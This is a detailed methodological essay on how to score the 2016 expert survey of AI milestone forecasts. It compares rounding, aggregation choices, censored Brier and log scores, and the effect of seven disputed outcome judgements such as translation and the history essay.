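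| 14% | Video from a new angle, transcription, open-ended questions, explaining moves | Subtitled films, reading aloud, random game, all Atari games, 5 km race, LEGO, top 40 song, Taylor Swift song, laws of a virtual world |
| 5.5% | | Newly discovered language, theorems, best-seller |
| 4% | | Putnam competition |

Without rounding, the total penalty is 6.92, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.216. With rounding, the score was 0.2125, so if anything rounding helped the researchers very slightly.

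| | Milestones | Total penalty, rounded | Total penalty, straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 10 | 5.62 | 4.69 |
| Not met | 22 | 1.18 | 2.23 |
| All | 32 | 6.80 | 6.92 |

Levermore was right that rounding down worsened the scores of forecasts for milestones that AI went on to meet. But it also improved the scores for milestones that AI had not met, and there were more than twice as many of those. Which effect is larger depends on Angry Birds alone. Using straight lines instead of rounding raises its forecast from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.39 to the total. Without Angry Birds, straight lines would have scored better than rounding. On the log score, they do better even with it included, at 0.626 against 0.646. Rounding probably made almost no difference to the overall result.

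Rounding distorted the number of successes the researchers seemed to expect. The straight-line forecasts add up to 9.2 milestones, close to the nine Levermore had estimated by eye, against 6.8 with rounding. AI met ten. Calibration is still uneven without rounding. The forecasts below 30% covered 21 milestones and add up to 2.9 expected successes, but AI met six. The forecasts between 35% and 54% covered eight milestones and add up to 3.8, but AI met two.

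### Mean or median?

These scores are based on medians, whereas the survey team's aggregate forecast is a mean of curves. According to Adamczewski, the choice between the two affects the results far more than the choice of curve.

Suppose three respondents give a milestone chances of 1%, 5% and 60% of happening by some early date. Their mean is 22% and their median is 5%. For a later date they give 40%, 95% and 99%, with a mean of 78% and a median of 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher because it ignores how far the outlying answer is from the other two. Adamczewski found this crossover in all six questions he plotted, which covered four occupations, all jobs and all tasks. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast, which will score better than the mean if it leans the right way and worse if it leans the wrong way. Adamczewski prefers the median, but rates his confidence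 that it is an improvement as "very low". His main reason is convenience, since taking the median of the respondents' probabilities at each year gives the same curve as taking the median of their years at each probability.

That helps with scoring, because the published median years are already points on the median curve and need no fitting. Levermore scored the median forecast for the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. The survey team's forecast is a mean over both halves and can be quite different. It reaches 50% after 9.6 years instead of 7 for the essay, and after 17.6 years instead of 8.5 for Go with human-scale practice.

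The median answers gave at least an even chance of being met within 5.5 years to eight milestones, while the survey team's aggregate forecast did so for only two, Angry Birds and poker. Of the other six, AI had met image grouping, list sorting and factoid questions by then, but not StarCraft, laundry or the 20-minute Atari test. The aggregate forecast's lower probabilities would improve the score on the three unmet milestones and worsen it on the three that were met. The published 50% years don't show which effect is larger, and calculating an exact score for the aggregate forecast requires the individual answers.

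Another way to combine forecasts is to average their quantiles, which here would mean averaging the years that people gave for each probability. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, reports theoretical and empirical support for this method. In this survey, however, the "never" answers make the average useless. In 2023 the median respondent gave 70 years for a 50% chance that machines could do every job, but the mean was 784,000 years.

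Another option is to average the odds instead of the probabilities, using a geometric mean. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method, called logarithmic pooling, lets an expert's very low probability strongly affect the result, which ordinary averaging does not. In Adamczewski's example, the ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. With the geometric mean of the odds, the same change lowers the combined probability from 3.2% to 1.0%. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether people who say 0.1% have good reason to. The method fails in this survey anyway, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast zero however many others disagree.

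Adamczewski's code, published on GitHub as *tadamcz/espai*, offers five families of curves, three fitting criteria and five ways of combining respondents, which makes 75 combinations for each form of the question. Most would probably give similar scores, but anyone scoring the survey should choose one before looking at the outcomes.

### Scoring the group or its members

An average forecast never has a worse Brier score than its members do on average, and simple algebra shows how much better it is. Let two forecasters say p₁ and p₂, let p̄ be their average, and let y be the outcome. Then

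½(p₁ − y)² + ½(p₂ − y)² − (p̄ − y)² = ((p₁ − p₂)/2)²

The left side is how much lower the average forecast's penalty is than the forecasters' mean penalty. The right side is a square, so it can't be negative. If one forecaster says 10% and the other 70%, and the milestone is met, their penalties are 0.81 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.45. The average forecast of 40% gets 0.36. If the milestone is not met, the mean penalty is 0.25 and the average forecast gets 0.16. The improvement is 0.09 in both cases because it depends only on how much the two forecasters disagree.

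Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same result for any number of forecasters and for a family of scores that includes the Brier score. The log score is not in that family, and its improvement depends on the outcome. For the same two forecasters, the improvement is 0.41 if the milestone is met and 0.14 if it is not.

AI researchers disagree enough that averaging their forecasts makes a large difference to the score. In 2023, the middle half of respondents' estimates of the chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. If half the respondents had said 30% and the other half 90%, the Brier score of the averaged forecast would have been 0.09 better than the respondents' own average score. With that much disagreement on every milestone, if the averaged forecasts scored 0.21, the respondents would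 have scored 0.30 on average, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

Unlike the mean forecast, the median forecast can get a larger penalty than the forecasters get on average. If three people say 10%, 10% and 90% and the milestone is met, the median forecast gets a penalty of 0.81, while the three people average 0.54 and their mean forecast gets 0.40. Levermore's 0.21 is a score for medians, so it puts no limit on how well or badly the typical respondent did.

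Averaging can also make forecasts less well calibrated. Suppose two researchers start from even odds, look at independent evidence, and each correctly conclude that a milestone has an 80% chance. Together their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%. Krüger shows that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces an underconfident one, and more so when the forecasters disagree more. An underconfident aggregate may therefore come from well-calibrated individuals. However, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) points out that plain averaging can suit overconfident experts, because it widens a range that was too narrow. Without individual scores, a well-calibrated average could come from either calibrated researchers who agreed or overconfident researchers whose disagreement made up for their overconfidence.

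The obvious remedy is to score each respondent, and the Brier score is better for this than the log score, because answers of 0% and 100% can make the log score infinite. Such answers are common in the fixed-years framing, where more than a quarter of those who gave a probability for the retail job in 2073 said 100%. A single 0% for a milestone that AI then meets makes the average log score of all the respondents infinite. Even in the fixed-probabilities framing, where nobody types 0% or 100%, many fitted curves come so close to those values that a computer can't tell the difference. Replacing every 0% with 1% would make the penalty for a miss 4.6, while replacing it with 0.1% would make it 6.9, and that arbitrary choice could change how respondents rank.

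### Two wordings, two scores

The two forms of the question produce different scores for the same population of experts, which casts doubt on the assumption so far that respondents had a single forecast in mind for the analyst to recover. Respondents who gave years thought that an AI-written top 40 song had a 50% chance after ten years, while those who gave probabilities put the ten-year chance at 27.5%. If the milestone counts as met by the deadline, the first forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 and the second 0.53. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.08. Respondents were assigned a form at random, so there is no reason to think that one half knew more about music than the other.

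AI Impacts reported that people "consistently" give later forecasts when asked for probabilities (the fixed-years framing) rather than years. Levermore doubted this for the narrow tasks, because only five of the ten milestones in his sample fitted the pattern. He counted speech transcription among those five, but AI Impacts' figures show an earlier forecast in the fixed-years framing, with a 65% chance at ten years against 50% in the other framing. The correct count is four milestones with later forecasts in the fixed-years framing, three with the same and three with earlier ones, which makes his case a little stronger.

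The full list of milestones favours AI Impacts. For 24 of the 32, one of the median years in the fixed-probabilities framing is exactly ten, so the two forms can be compared without drawing any curve. The fixed-years answers are later for 15 of them, the same for five and earlier for four. Of the other eight, six are clearly later and two are too close to call. Levermore's sample happened to include none of the milestones with the largest gaps, which are the ones that respondents thought AI would almost certainly reach within ten years:

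| Ten-year chance, fixed-probabilities framing | Milestones | Average ten-year chance, fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 51% |
| 50% | 15 | 42% |
| 10% | 3 | 9% |

For telephone banking and the 20-minute Atari test, the gap is between 90% and 40%. Some of this narrowing must be noise, since each median rests on perhaps 12 to 26 people and extreme values in one small sample tend to be less extreme in another. But noise alone would not make the fixed-years answers later so much more often than earlier. The effect exists, as AI Impacts says, though Levermore is right that it is not universal. Across the 24 milestones, one half of the respondents expected about 13 successes within ten years and the other half expected about ten.

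Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which form gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the two. Adamczewski also combines them, though he concedes that a purist might say the experts' opinion is undefined or unstable, and that the survey measures something other than disagreement. For scoring, it seems best to report both forms as well as the average, since the gap between the two forms is also a finding about the forecasters.

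The fixed-years respondents, whom Levermore left out, can be roughly scored even at 5.5 years. If the chance of meeting each milestone built up evenly over the first ten years, 55% of the ten-year probability had accumulated by then. With Levermore's outcomes, the fixed-years medians score 0.201, against 0.216 for the fixed-probabilities medians. Averaging the two forecasts for each milestone gives 0.199, better than either, as expected from the algebra of disagreement. The fixed-years forecasts do slightly better even though they add up to only 7.1 successes and AI met ten milestones. But their advantage depends on the assumption of even build-up. If only 40% of the ten-year chance had accumulated by 5.5 years, they would score 0.219, slightly worse than the fixed-probabilities forecasts.

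## How can a forecast be scored before the milestone is reached?

A fitted curve gives the chance that AI has met a milestone by any given year, but the 22 milestones that Levermore judged unmet have no actual date to compare with the curve. Their dates are *right-censored*, meaning they are known only to be later than the day of scoring. Several methods can still score the forecasts fairly, as long as the calculation includes the unmet milestones.

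### The trouble with scoring only what has happened

Leaving out the unmet milestones until AI meets them would make the researchers look much too cautious. In Levermore's figures, the ten met milestones have an average Brier penalty of 0.56, far worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time, while the 22 unmet ones average 0.05.

A perfect forecaster would score nearly as badly on the milestones that were met. Suppose 100 milestones each have a true 30% chance of happening by the scoring date, and the forecaster says 30% for every one. About 30 happen, with a penalty of 0.49 each, and 70 do not, with a penalty of 0.09 each. The average penalty is 0.21, the same as Levermore's overall score. A high average on the met milestones is therefore not evidence of bad forecasting.

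The same thing happens with dates. Take a forecast in which the chance of "not yet" halves every ten years:

F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/10)

A forecast can be written as F(t), the chance that AI meets a milestone within t years. If F(t) is an exponential curve with a median of ten years, an unmet milestone has a 6.7% chance of being met in each year. If this forecast is exactly right for each of 100 milestones, about 50 will be met within ten years, after 4.4 years on average, which is 5.6 years before the median date. The other 50 will take about 24 years on average, but a table of milestones met in the first ten years leaves them out, so the forecasts look too late even though they are exactly right.

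Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, used 10,000 simulated observations to show that scoring only extreme outcomes can make an exaggerated forecast look better. One forecast made perfect use of the available information, and another added a large constant to it. Over all the observations, the perfect forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the exaggerated one 2.51. Among the highest 5% of observations, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, someone who had given 90% to every milestone in the 2016 survey would have had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01 on the ten that Levermore counted as met, and 0.56 on all 32.

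*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that even sorting forecasts by outcome and judging each group separately introduces a bias. Forecasts can safely be sorted by the probability given, as in a calibration table. Leaving out only some of the unmet milestones is a milder form of the same mistake. If an analyst dropped eight of Levermore's 22 unmet milestones because no lab had seriously tried them, the share met would rise from 31% to 42%, and well-calibrated forecasters would seem too cautious.

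### Checking every milestone on one date

The simplest sound method is to pick a date and ask of every milestone whether AI has met it by then. If c is the number of years from the survey to that date, the penalty is

(F(c) − y)²

where y is 1 for a met milestone and 0 for an unmet one. This is the ordinary Brier score at a fixed horizon. It is proper because every milestone has a definite answer on the chosen date, even if its eventual date is unknown. The analyst must choose the date without regard to the outcomes, though. Someone who waits for a run of successes before scoring will find too many of them.

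Suppose that AI met milestone A five years after the survey and had not met milestone B after ten. With the exponential curve above, each milestone had a 50% chance of being met by year ten, so both forecasts get a penalty of 0.25.

This method ignores timing. Milestone A would get the same penalty whether AI had met it in the first month or the last. The deadline also matters too much, because a milestone met a week late counts as unmet.

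### Adding up the score over time

Instead of checking once, an analyst can check at every moment from the survey to the scoring date and add up the penalties. While the milestone is unmet, the right answer is 0 and the penalty is F(t)². Once AI has met it, the right answer is 1 and the penalty is (1 − F(t))². For a milestone met after T years, the total is

∫₀ᵀ F(t)² dt + ∫ from T to c of (1 − F(t))² dt

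For an unmet milestone, only the first kind of penalty applies, and it runs all the way to the scoring date:

∫ from 0 to c of F(t)² dt

Statisticians call this the integrated Brier score. Without the cut-off at c, it would be the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* as the integral of the Brier scores over all possible thresholds. The score is measured in years. For a forecaster who names a single definite date, it is the number of years between that date and the real one.

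For the exponential curve, the integrals have closed forms that a pocket calculator can handle:

∫ from 0 to b of F(t)² dt = b − 28.85 × (1 − 2^(−b/10)) + 7.21 × (1 − 2^(−b/5))

∫ from a to b of (1 − F(t))² dt = 7.21 × (2^(−a/5) − 2^(−b/5))

Milestone A's Brier penalties sum to 0.16 over the five years before AI met it and 1.80 over the five years after, for a total of 1.96. Milestone B's total is 0.98. The average penalty over the ten years is therefore 0.196 for A and 0.098 for B.

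A week's delay now has little effect on the score. If the forecast is about 90% around that time, an extra week without the milestone adds only 0.0015 to the ten-year average. The score is proper because reporting the honest probability minimizes the expected penalty at each moment, and therefore also in the sum. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) showed in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* that the CRPS stays proper when some thresholds have more weight than others. A cut-off at c is the special case in which dates before c have full weight and later dates have none.

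These averages are not comparable with Levermore's 0.21, because they include the early years, when it is easy to be right. For example, Alexander dated the simple Python code milestone to 2021, about five years after the survey. With straight lines drawn between the median answers, the forecast for this milestone gets a penalty of 0.57 at 5.5 years but averages only 0.14 over the first 6.5 years, because the low forecast was correct for most of that time. A baseline therefore needs to be scored over the same period as the researchers' forecasts.

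The cut-off must also be the same for met and unmet milestones. An earlier adaptation, the *survival-CRPS*, stopped the sum at the scoring date for unmet milestones but continued it indefinitely for met ones. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that this is improper. With the exponential curve, milestone A would get 3.76 instead of 1.96, and B would still get 0.98. A forecaster could bring A back down to 1.96 by making the curve jump to 100% at year ten. The jump would not affect B's score, because the sum for B stops at year ten. Forecasters would therefore score best by declaring every milestone certain to happen by the scoring date. Lower scores are meant to be better, but in a simulation by Rindt and colleagues, the true distribution had a survival-CRPS of 3.88 and a deliberately false one had 1.65.

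### The censored log score

The log score has a version for dates too. For a met milestone, it uses the *density* f(T), which is the slope of the forecast curve at the date when AI met the milestone. For an unmet milestone, it uses the probability of "not yet":

met after T years: −ln f(T)

not met by year c: −ln(1 − F(c))

The slope of the exponential curve after t years is 0.0693 × 2^(−t/10). At year five it is 0.049, so the probability was rising by 4.9 percentage points a year. Milestone A therefore gets a score of −ln 0.049 = 3.02, and milestone B gets −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

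To see why this is proper, imagine dividing the ten years into 120 monthly boxes and adding one more box for "later". Each milestone ends up in exactly one box, and the ordinary log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to it. The density does the same job with very narrow boxes. Rindt and colleagues give a short proof for the continuous case. The expected cost of reporting a curve other than the true one is

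G(c) × D₁ + D₂

where G(c) is the true chance that AI meets the milestone by the scoring date. D₁ measures the error about *when* AI meets it, among the cases where it does so in time, and D₂ measures the error about *whether* it does. Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is never negative and is zero only when they match. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, also proves that an extension of the log score to censored data is strictly proper.

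The "not yet" term is essential because, if an analyst scored only the met milestones by −ln f(T), a forecaster could lower the penalties by putting all the probability into the first ten years. With the exponential curve, that would double every density and lower each penalty by 0.69. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, found this bias in earlier scores that focused on one region of a distribution, and proposed the censored version to remove it. With the "not yet" term, a forecast confined to the first ten years gets an infinite penalty for milestone B.

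The logarithm is just as necessary. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared five forecasters. A forecaster who systematically expected failures too early scored best on the plain density, but on both the CRPS and the log score she ranked behind a forecaster who had the same information and used it correctly.

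The censored log score's main drawback for the survey is that it depends on the slope of the curve, which respondents never gave. If an analyst joins the median answers for Python code with straight lines, the slope jumps from 3.3 to 5.7 percentage points a year at year three. The penalty would be 3.40 if AI met the milestone the day before the third anniversary and 2.86 the day after, purely because of how the curve was drawn. The integrated Brier score uses the height of the curve, which has no jumps.

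The size of the log score also has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the unit of time. Measuring in months instead of years divides the density by 12, which adds 2.48 to the penalty for each milestone that has been met. The addition is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

With milestones A and B, all three methods agree on which of three exponential forecasts did best:

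| Median of the forecast | Brier at year ten | Average Brier over ten years | Censored log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.313 | 0.186 | 2.03 |
| 10 years | 0.250 | 0.147 | 1.85 |
| 20 years | 0.293 | 0.167 | 1.94 |

The scores will not always agree. For the survey, the yes-or-no score at ten years seems the best headline figure because it doesn't require exact dates, or a curve for people who answered in the fixed-years framing. The integrated score is a useful second measure because it accounts for when AI met each milestone.

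### Why medical studies need weights and this survey doesn't

Most of this theory comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death or a relapse. Patients join a study at different times, and some move away or stop replying. At the five-year mark, the researchers don't know what happened to the patients who dropped out of contact.

Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, reweighted patients to account for those lost from observation. If only half of the patients are still under observation after five years, each one known to be alive at that point counts twice, to make up for one who was lost. A patient who died earlier gets a weight based on the share still under observation at the time of death. In large samples, random losses then don't affect the score, but the weights must be correct and must not come from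 the forecast being scored. In simulations in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026), scores that used each forecast's own probabilities to fill in the missing information sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

Weighting is unnecessary within one round of the survey. Respondents made all their forecasts at about the same time, and the analyst checks every milestone on the same day. No forecast drops out before the scoring date, so every weight is 1.

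Weights become an issue only if someone pools the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, which have been running for different lengths of time. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) studies data like these, in which the end of observation is known for every case. It scores each horizon using only the cases that have been under observation for that long, whether or not the milestone was met. A three-year score can therefore use all three surveys, but a ten-year score can use only the 2016 survey. The ten-year score should leave out even the 2022 milestones that AI has already met, although their ten-year outcome is settled. The unmet ones can't be scored until 2032, so until then the score would include only successes from that survey.

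Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) show in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the reweighted Brier score and the censored log score can both become improper when a study ends while some cases are still open. Those cases cause bias because they contribute nothing to the score, since neither the event nor a loss to follow-up is ever recorded for them. The bias disappears if every case ends in one or the other. An analyst can meet that condition by recording each unmet milestone as "not yet" on the common scoring date, even for milestones that AI may never reach.

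Based on simulations with data sets of different sizes, Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable evaluation. The survey had only 32 milestones in 2016.

### Forecasts beyond the scoring date

Two forecasters might agree on everything up to year ten, including a 50% chance that AI will have met the milestone by then. If it hasn't, one expects it to do so in year eleven, and the other expects it to take two centuries. No method can distinguish the two forecasts at year ten, because both gave the same probability to everything that has happened so far. More generally, Jonkers and colleagues show that a score can be strictly proper only for the part of the forecast curve that the observations reach.

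The median 2016 respondent gave AI a 10% chance of producing publishable theorems within ten years and a 50% chance within fifty. For a milestone like this, a check after ten years tests little more than the 10% estimate. The forecast would score badly if AI met the milestone in year nine, and well if AI had not met it by year ten. In the second case, a forecast with a median of 500 years would also score well.

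Taggart and colleagues work out what this means for single-year forecasts. An analyst can still score a median date by replacing any date after the scoring date, whether forecast or actual, with the scoring date itself. A median forecast of ten years is then off by five years for milestone A and by zero for milestone B. There is no sound score of this kind for an average date, because the average depends on the part of the curve beyond the scoring date.

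### Uncertain dates and milestones met before the survey

Statisticians call it *interval censoring* when AI met a milestone at some unknown time between two dates, such as between a test that a system failed and a later one that it passed. They call it *left censoring* when all that is known is that AI met the milestone by a certain date. Strictly speaking, most of the survey's successes are left-censored, because a task was feasible some time before anyone demonstrated it.

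The principle that Jonkers and colleagues apply to right-censored data extends naturally to these cases: blur the forecast in the same way as the observation, then score it as usual. For the log score, that means using the probability of everything that remains possible. With the same exponential curve:

| What is known | Formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI met it after exactly 5 years | −ln f(5) | 3.02 |
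| AI met it between years 4 and 5 | −ln(F(5) − F(4)) | 2.98 |
| AI met it at some time in the first 6 years | −ln F(6) | 1.08 |
| AI had not met it by year 10 | −ln(1 − F(10)) | 0.69 |

The penalty tends to be lower when less is known about the milestone's date, so these scores can be used to compare two forecasters on the same milestone, but not to compare different milestones.

The yes-or-no score at a fixed horizon needs no change unless the horizon falls inside the uncertain period. Skipping the uncertain period would make the integrated score improper, because the skipped dates would depend on when AI met the milestone. A safer method is to fix a calendar in advance, such as every anniversary of the survey, and add up the Brier penalties on those days for every milestone.

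In the extreme case, AI had already met the milestone before the survey began, so the correct probability is 1 from the first day. The exponential forecast's average Brier penalty over ten years is then 0.54, compared with 0.196 for milestone A. Its log score is infinite because the curve starts from zero, which assigns no probability to the milestone having already been met. The gamma curves that the survey team fitted to the 2016 answers also start from zero.

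If Alexander's dates are right, the poker, image grouping and Python code milestones had already been reached before the 2022 survey. Leaving them out does not recreate the trap, because the rule depends only on events before the forecasts. A score that includes them partly measures how well respondents knew the state of the field at the time, while one that excludes them measures only their foresight, so it would be sensible to report both.

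### Several horizons are not several tests

An analyst with ten years of data could score the 2016 forecasts on every anniversary and obtain 320 results from 32 milestones. These results provide less evidence than 320 separate milestones would, because all ten results for a milestone depend on the one date when AI meets it. A milestone met in year four counts as met at every later check, and one still unmet at year ten was also unmet at every earlier check.

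If the exponential curve is correct, a milestone's status at year ten has a correlation of 0.93 with its status at year nine and 0.64 with its status at year five. The average of ten yearly checks on one milestone is then about as noisy as one and a half independent checks, so treating the ten as independent would make the margin of error about 2.6 times too small.

Plotting scores at several horizons is still useful because it can show, for instance, that forecasts were too low in the early years and too high later, which a single total would hide. To estimate the uncertainty, though, the analyst should resample whole milestones, keeping all the checks on each one together. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the milestones are related.

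### Filling in the years that nobody asked about

A reader of Levermore's post suggested a way to score the fixed-years answers before their first ten years were up, by assuming a constant chance in each year. If a respondent gives a probability P for h years, the chance by year t is then

1 − (1 − P)^(t/h)

If the yearly chance of reaching a milestone that hasn't yet been reached stays constant, a forecast of 50% within ten years implies 32% within 5.5 years. A straight line from zero would give 27.5%.

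Assuming a constant yearly chance is easy and, unlike a straight line, never gives a probability above 100%. But it doesn't match the views of the respondents, who expected a slow start followed by a period in which success became much more likely. With a constant yearly chance and a median of ten years, the probability would reach 10% after 1.5 years and 90% after 33. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 13 of the 32 milestones had a median of ten years and a 10% year of five, and none of those 13 had a 90% year later than 20. For all 32 milestones, the median 10% answer is later than a constant chance would imply, and the median 90% answer is earlier.

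The fixed-years medians for laundry folding also imply a yearly chance that changes over time, from about 8% in the first decade to 20% in the second and about 5% after that. If the chance was also rising within the first decade, a constant rate puts too much of the probability in the early years.

For those thirteen milestones, straight lines between the fixed-probabilities answers give 14% at 5.5 years, while a constant yearly chance gives 32%. Both reach 50% at year ten. Even the straight line from zero, which underlies the fixed-years score of 0.201, may put too much probability early. The fixed-probabilities respondents' answers imply that only 28% of the ten-year probability had built up by 5.5 years, compared with 55% on a straight line from zero.

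Assuming a constant chance is therefore a poor way to reconstruct what respondents believed, though it may still be useful as a simple competing forecast. It would be better to fill the gap using the shape of the curve from people who answered the other form of the question.

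## How much does the score depend on disputed outcomes?

Each of these scores depends on 32 *outcome judgements*, decisions about whether AI had met a milestone by the date of scoring. In 2023, people who had read the survey closely disagreed about seven of them. The 2016 forecasts get a Brier score from 0.14 to 0.26, depending on whose judgements one accepts, and the top of that range is worse than the score for answering 50% every time.

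### What labs could do and what they showed

AI Impacts asked what a leading lab could do, but judges can only see what labs have demonstrated. A demonstration may be missing just because nobody with enough money was interested.

Angry Birds is the clearest case. The questionnaire mentioned an AI competition with the same goal, so some people were trying, but in 2023 people usually explained the lack of success by saying that no leading lab had made a serious attempt. When a reader asked Levermore how much more the labs could have done, he considered four unmet milestones: Angry Birds, the 20-minute Atari test, laundry, and Go with human-scale practice. He guessed that labs would have had a 40–50% chance of meeting two of them if they had started a year earlier. He had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and put little weight on the answer.

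Errors of this kind all make forecasters look too optimistic about AI. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are feasible but labs have demonstrated only 24. A forecaster who gave each task a 30% chance was exactly right about the share that is feasible, but her forecasts look six percentage points too high.

### What one judgement is worth

A forecast of p gets a Brier penalty of p² if the milestone is unmet and (1 − p)² if it is met. Changing the outcome from unmet to met therefore changes the penalty by

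(1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p

and the mean over 32 milestones by (1 − 2p)/32. That is 0.025 for a 10% forecast, nothing for a 50% forecast and −0.025 for a 90% forecast. People can argue about a milestone with a 50% forecast for as long as they like without affecting the score.

Levermore revised his first published score of 0.19 when he changed two outcomes. He changed StarCraft from met to unmet and "explain a machine's game moves" from unmet to met, so his count of met milestones stayed at ten. The StarCraft change did not affect the score because the forecast was 50%. The other milestone had a 10% forecast, and changing its outcome raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125.

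Angry Birds also had a 50% forecast after Levermore's rounding, so his score would be the same even if labs could easily have won. Drawing straight lines between the survey answers instead gives a forecast of 80%, and counting the milestone as feasible would then improve the score from 0.216 to 0.198.

The same change of outcome shifts the log score by ln((1 − p)/p)/32, which is again zero at 50% and is 0.069 at 10%. At 1% the shift is 0.144, compared with 0.031 on the Brier score, so a dispute about an outcome forecasters had thought nearly impossible can dominate the log score.

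### The seven disputes

The milestone behind the revision has perhaps the weakest evidence of the seven. It requires a system that can explain a machine's moves, in any game machines play well, in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman". Alexander pointed to Meta's AI for the negotiation game Diplomacy, and to a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT explained all its moves before it started making impossible ones. Levermore then played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found its explanations good. He also asked it to imagine watching a game-playing program called Agent57, got a clear summary, and changed his judgement to met. But the Agent57 game was imaginary, and neither test compared an explanation with the real choices of a machine that plays well. The best argument for counting the milestone as met is that an explanation can feel concise and complete to a layman without being true.

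Zach Stein-Perlman, of AI Impacts, thought that AI had not met the Python milestone, because language models such as Codex had seen quicksort in their training data and so were not "given only" a definition and some examples. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task. In the StarCraft milestone, the system is similarly given a video of the screen, and he didn't think that ruled out training on other things. The wording of the Go milestone supports him, because it explicitly limits training with the phrase "training only on" a certain number of games. But the sorting examples would be pointless for a system that had already memorized quicksort. Levermore was unsure, and both readings seem defensible.

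Alexander at first counted transcription as unmet because he remembered the standard as matching the best human transcribers. He withdrew the objection when Levermore pointed out that the survey's standard was "a typical human". Levermore's evidence was that OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, came close to professional transcribers in English. But the milestone also requires handling a variety of accents and a noisy environment, and another reader who tried Whisper on such a recording thought a typical person would have done better.

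The translation milestone requires AI to match a bilingual person with no skill in translating, across most kinds of text and most popular languages. Alexander counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI, and called this "questionable anecdata". A reader who spoke English and Italian said AI was usually better than him but struggled with idioms. Alexander eventually accepted Levermore's judgement, but said he was least sure about translation. Nobody had tested most types of text or most popular languages.

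Levermore counted the history essay as unmet because he couldn't find a fully AI-written school essay that had earned high marks. One teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or lower. A philosophy professor had said that ChatGPT wrote the best paper in his class, but Levermore suspected that the student had written part of it. Another reader had ChatGPT write an essay on the survey's example topic, whaling and the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave it 5 out of 9, or perhaps 6, which is a good pass but not a high grade.

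Alexander then found essays by Microsoft's new Bing chatbot that Levermore agreed were good enough. Levermore still left the milestone as unmet because he judged that the chatbot had come out after his cut-off date, though he conceded that OpenAI must have built the model before then. Under the survey's definition, a task is feasible if a lab's existing model can do it, so the essay milestone should count as met. Counting it gives 11 met milestones and a score of 0.24. The outcomes in Alexander's article give the same result.

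The other two disputes barely affect the score. Levermore first counted the StarCraft milestone as met. Alexander objected that DeepMind's program AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Levermore thought that "the best human players" could mean professionals, whom AlphaStar had beaten more than half the time, but he decided that it probably meant the very best and changed his judgement. One reader argued that the milestone was still feasible, because DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's actions per minute to avoid boring wins by sheer speed, and an unrestricted version could probably beat anyone. For list sorting, Stein-Perlman felt strongly that language models didn't count, but he deferred to Levermore, who had found a different system that sorted up to a billion numbers over three times faster than a standard program. However, the milestone requires a system that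 has *learned* to sort, and speed doesn't show that this one had.

| Milestone | Levermore's revised judgement | Forecast, rounded | Effect of reversing it | Forecast, straight line | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain game moves | Met | 10% | −0.025 | 14% | −0.023 |
| Transcription | Met | 10% | −0.025 | 14% | −0.023 |
| Python code | Met | 10% | −0.025 | 24% | −0.016 |
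| Translation | Unmet | 10% | +0.025 | 35% | +0.009 |
| History essay | Unmet | 10% | +0.025 | 38% | +0.008 |
| Sorting lists | Met | 50% | 0 | 54% | +0.003 |
| StarCraft | Unmet | 50% | 0 | 54% | −0.003 |

### From the strictest judge to the most lenient

A judge who took the strict side in all seven disputes would find six milestones met. The most lenient judge would find 13.

| Judgements | Milestones met | Brier score, rounded | Brier score, straight lines |
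|---|---|---|---|
| All seven unmet | 6 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Levermore's first list | 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Levermore's revised list | 10 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Alexander's article | 11 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| All seven met | 13 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The researchers' Brier score gets worse as a judge counts more of the disputed milestones as met, because the researchers had thought most of them unlikely. The disputes also make it unclear whether the researchers expected AI to meet too many milestones by 2023 or too few. Their straight-line forecasts add up to about nine, while AI met six by a strict judgment and 13 by a generous one.

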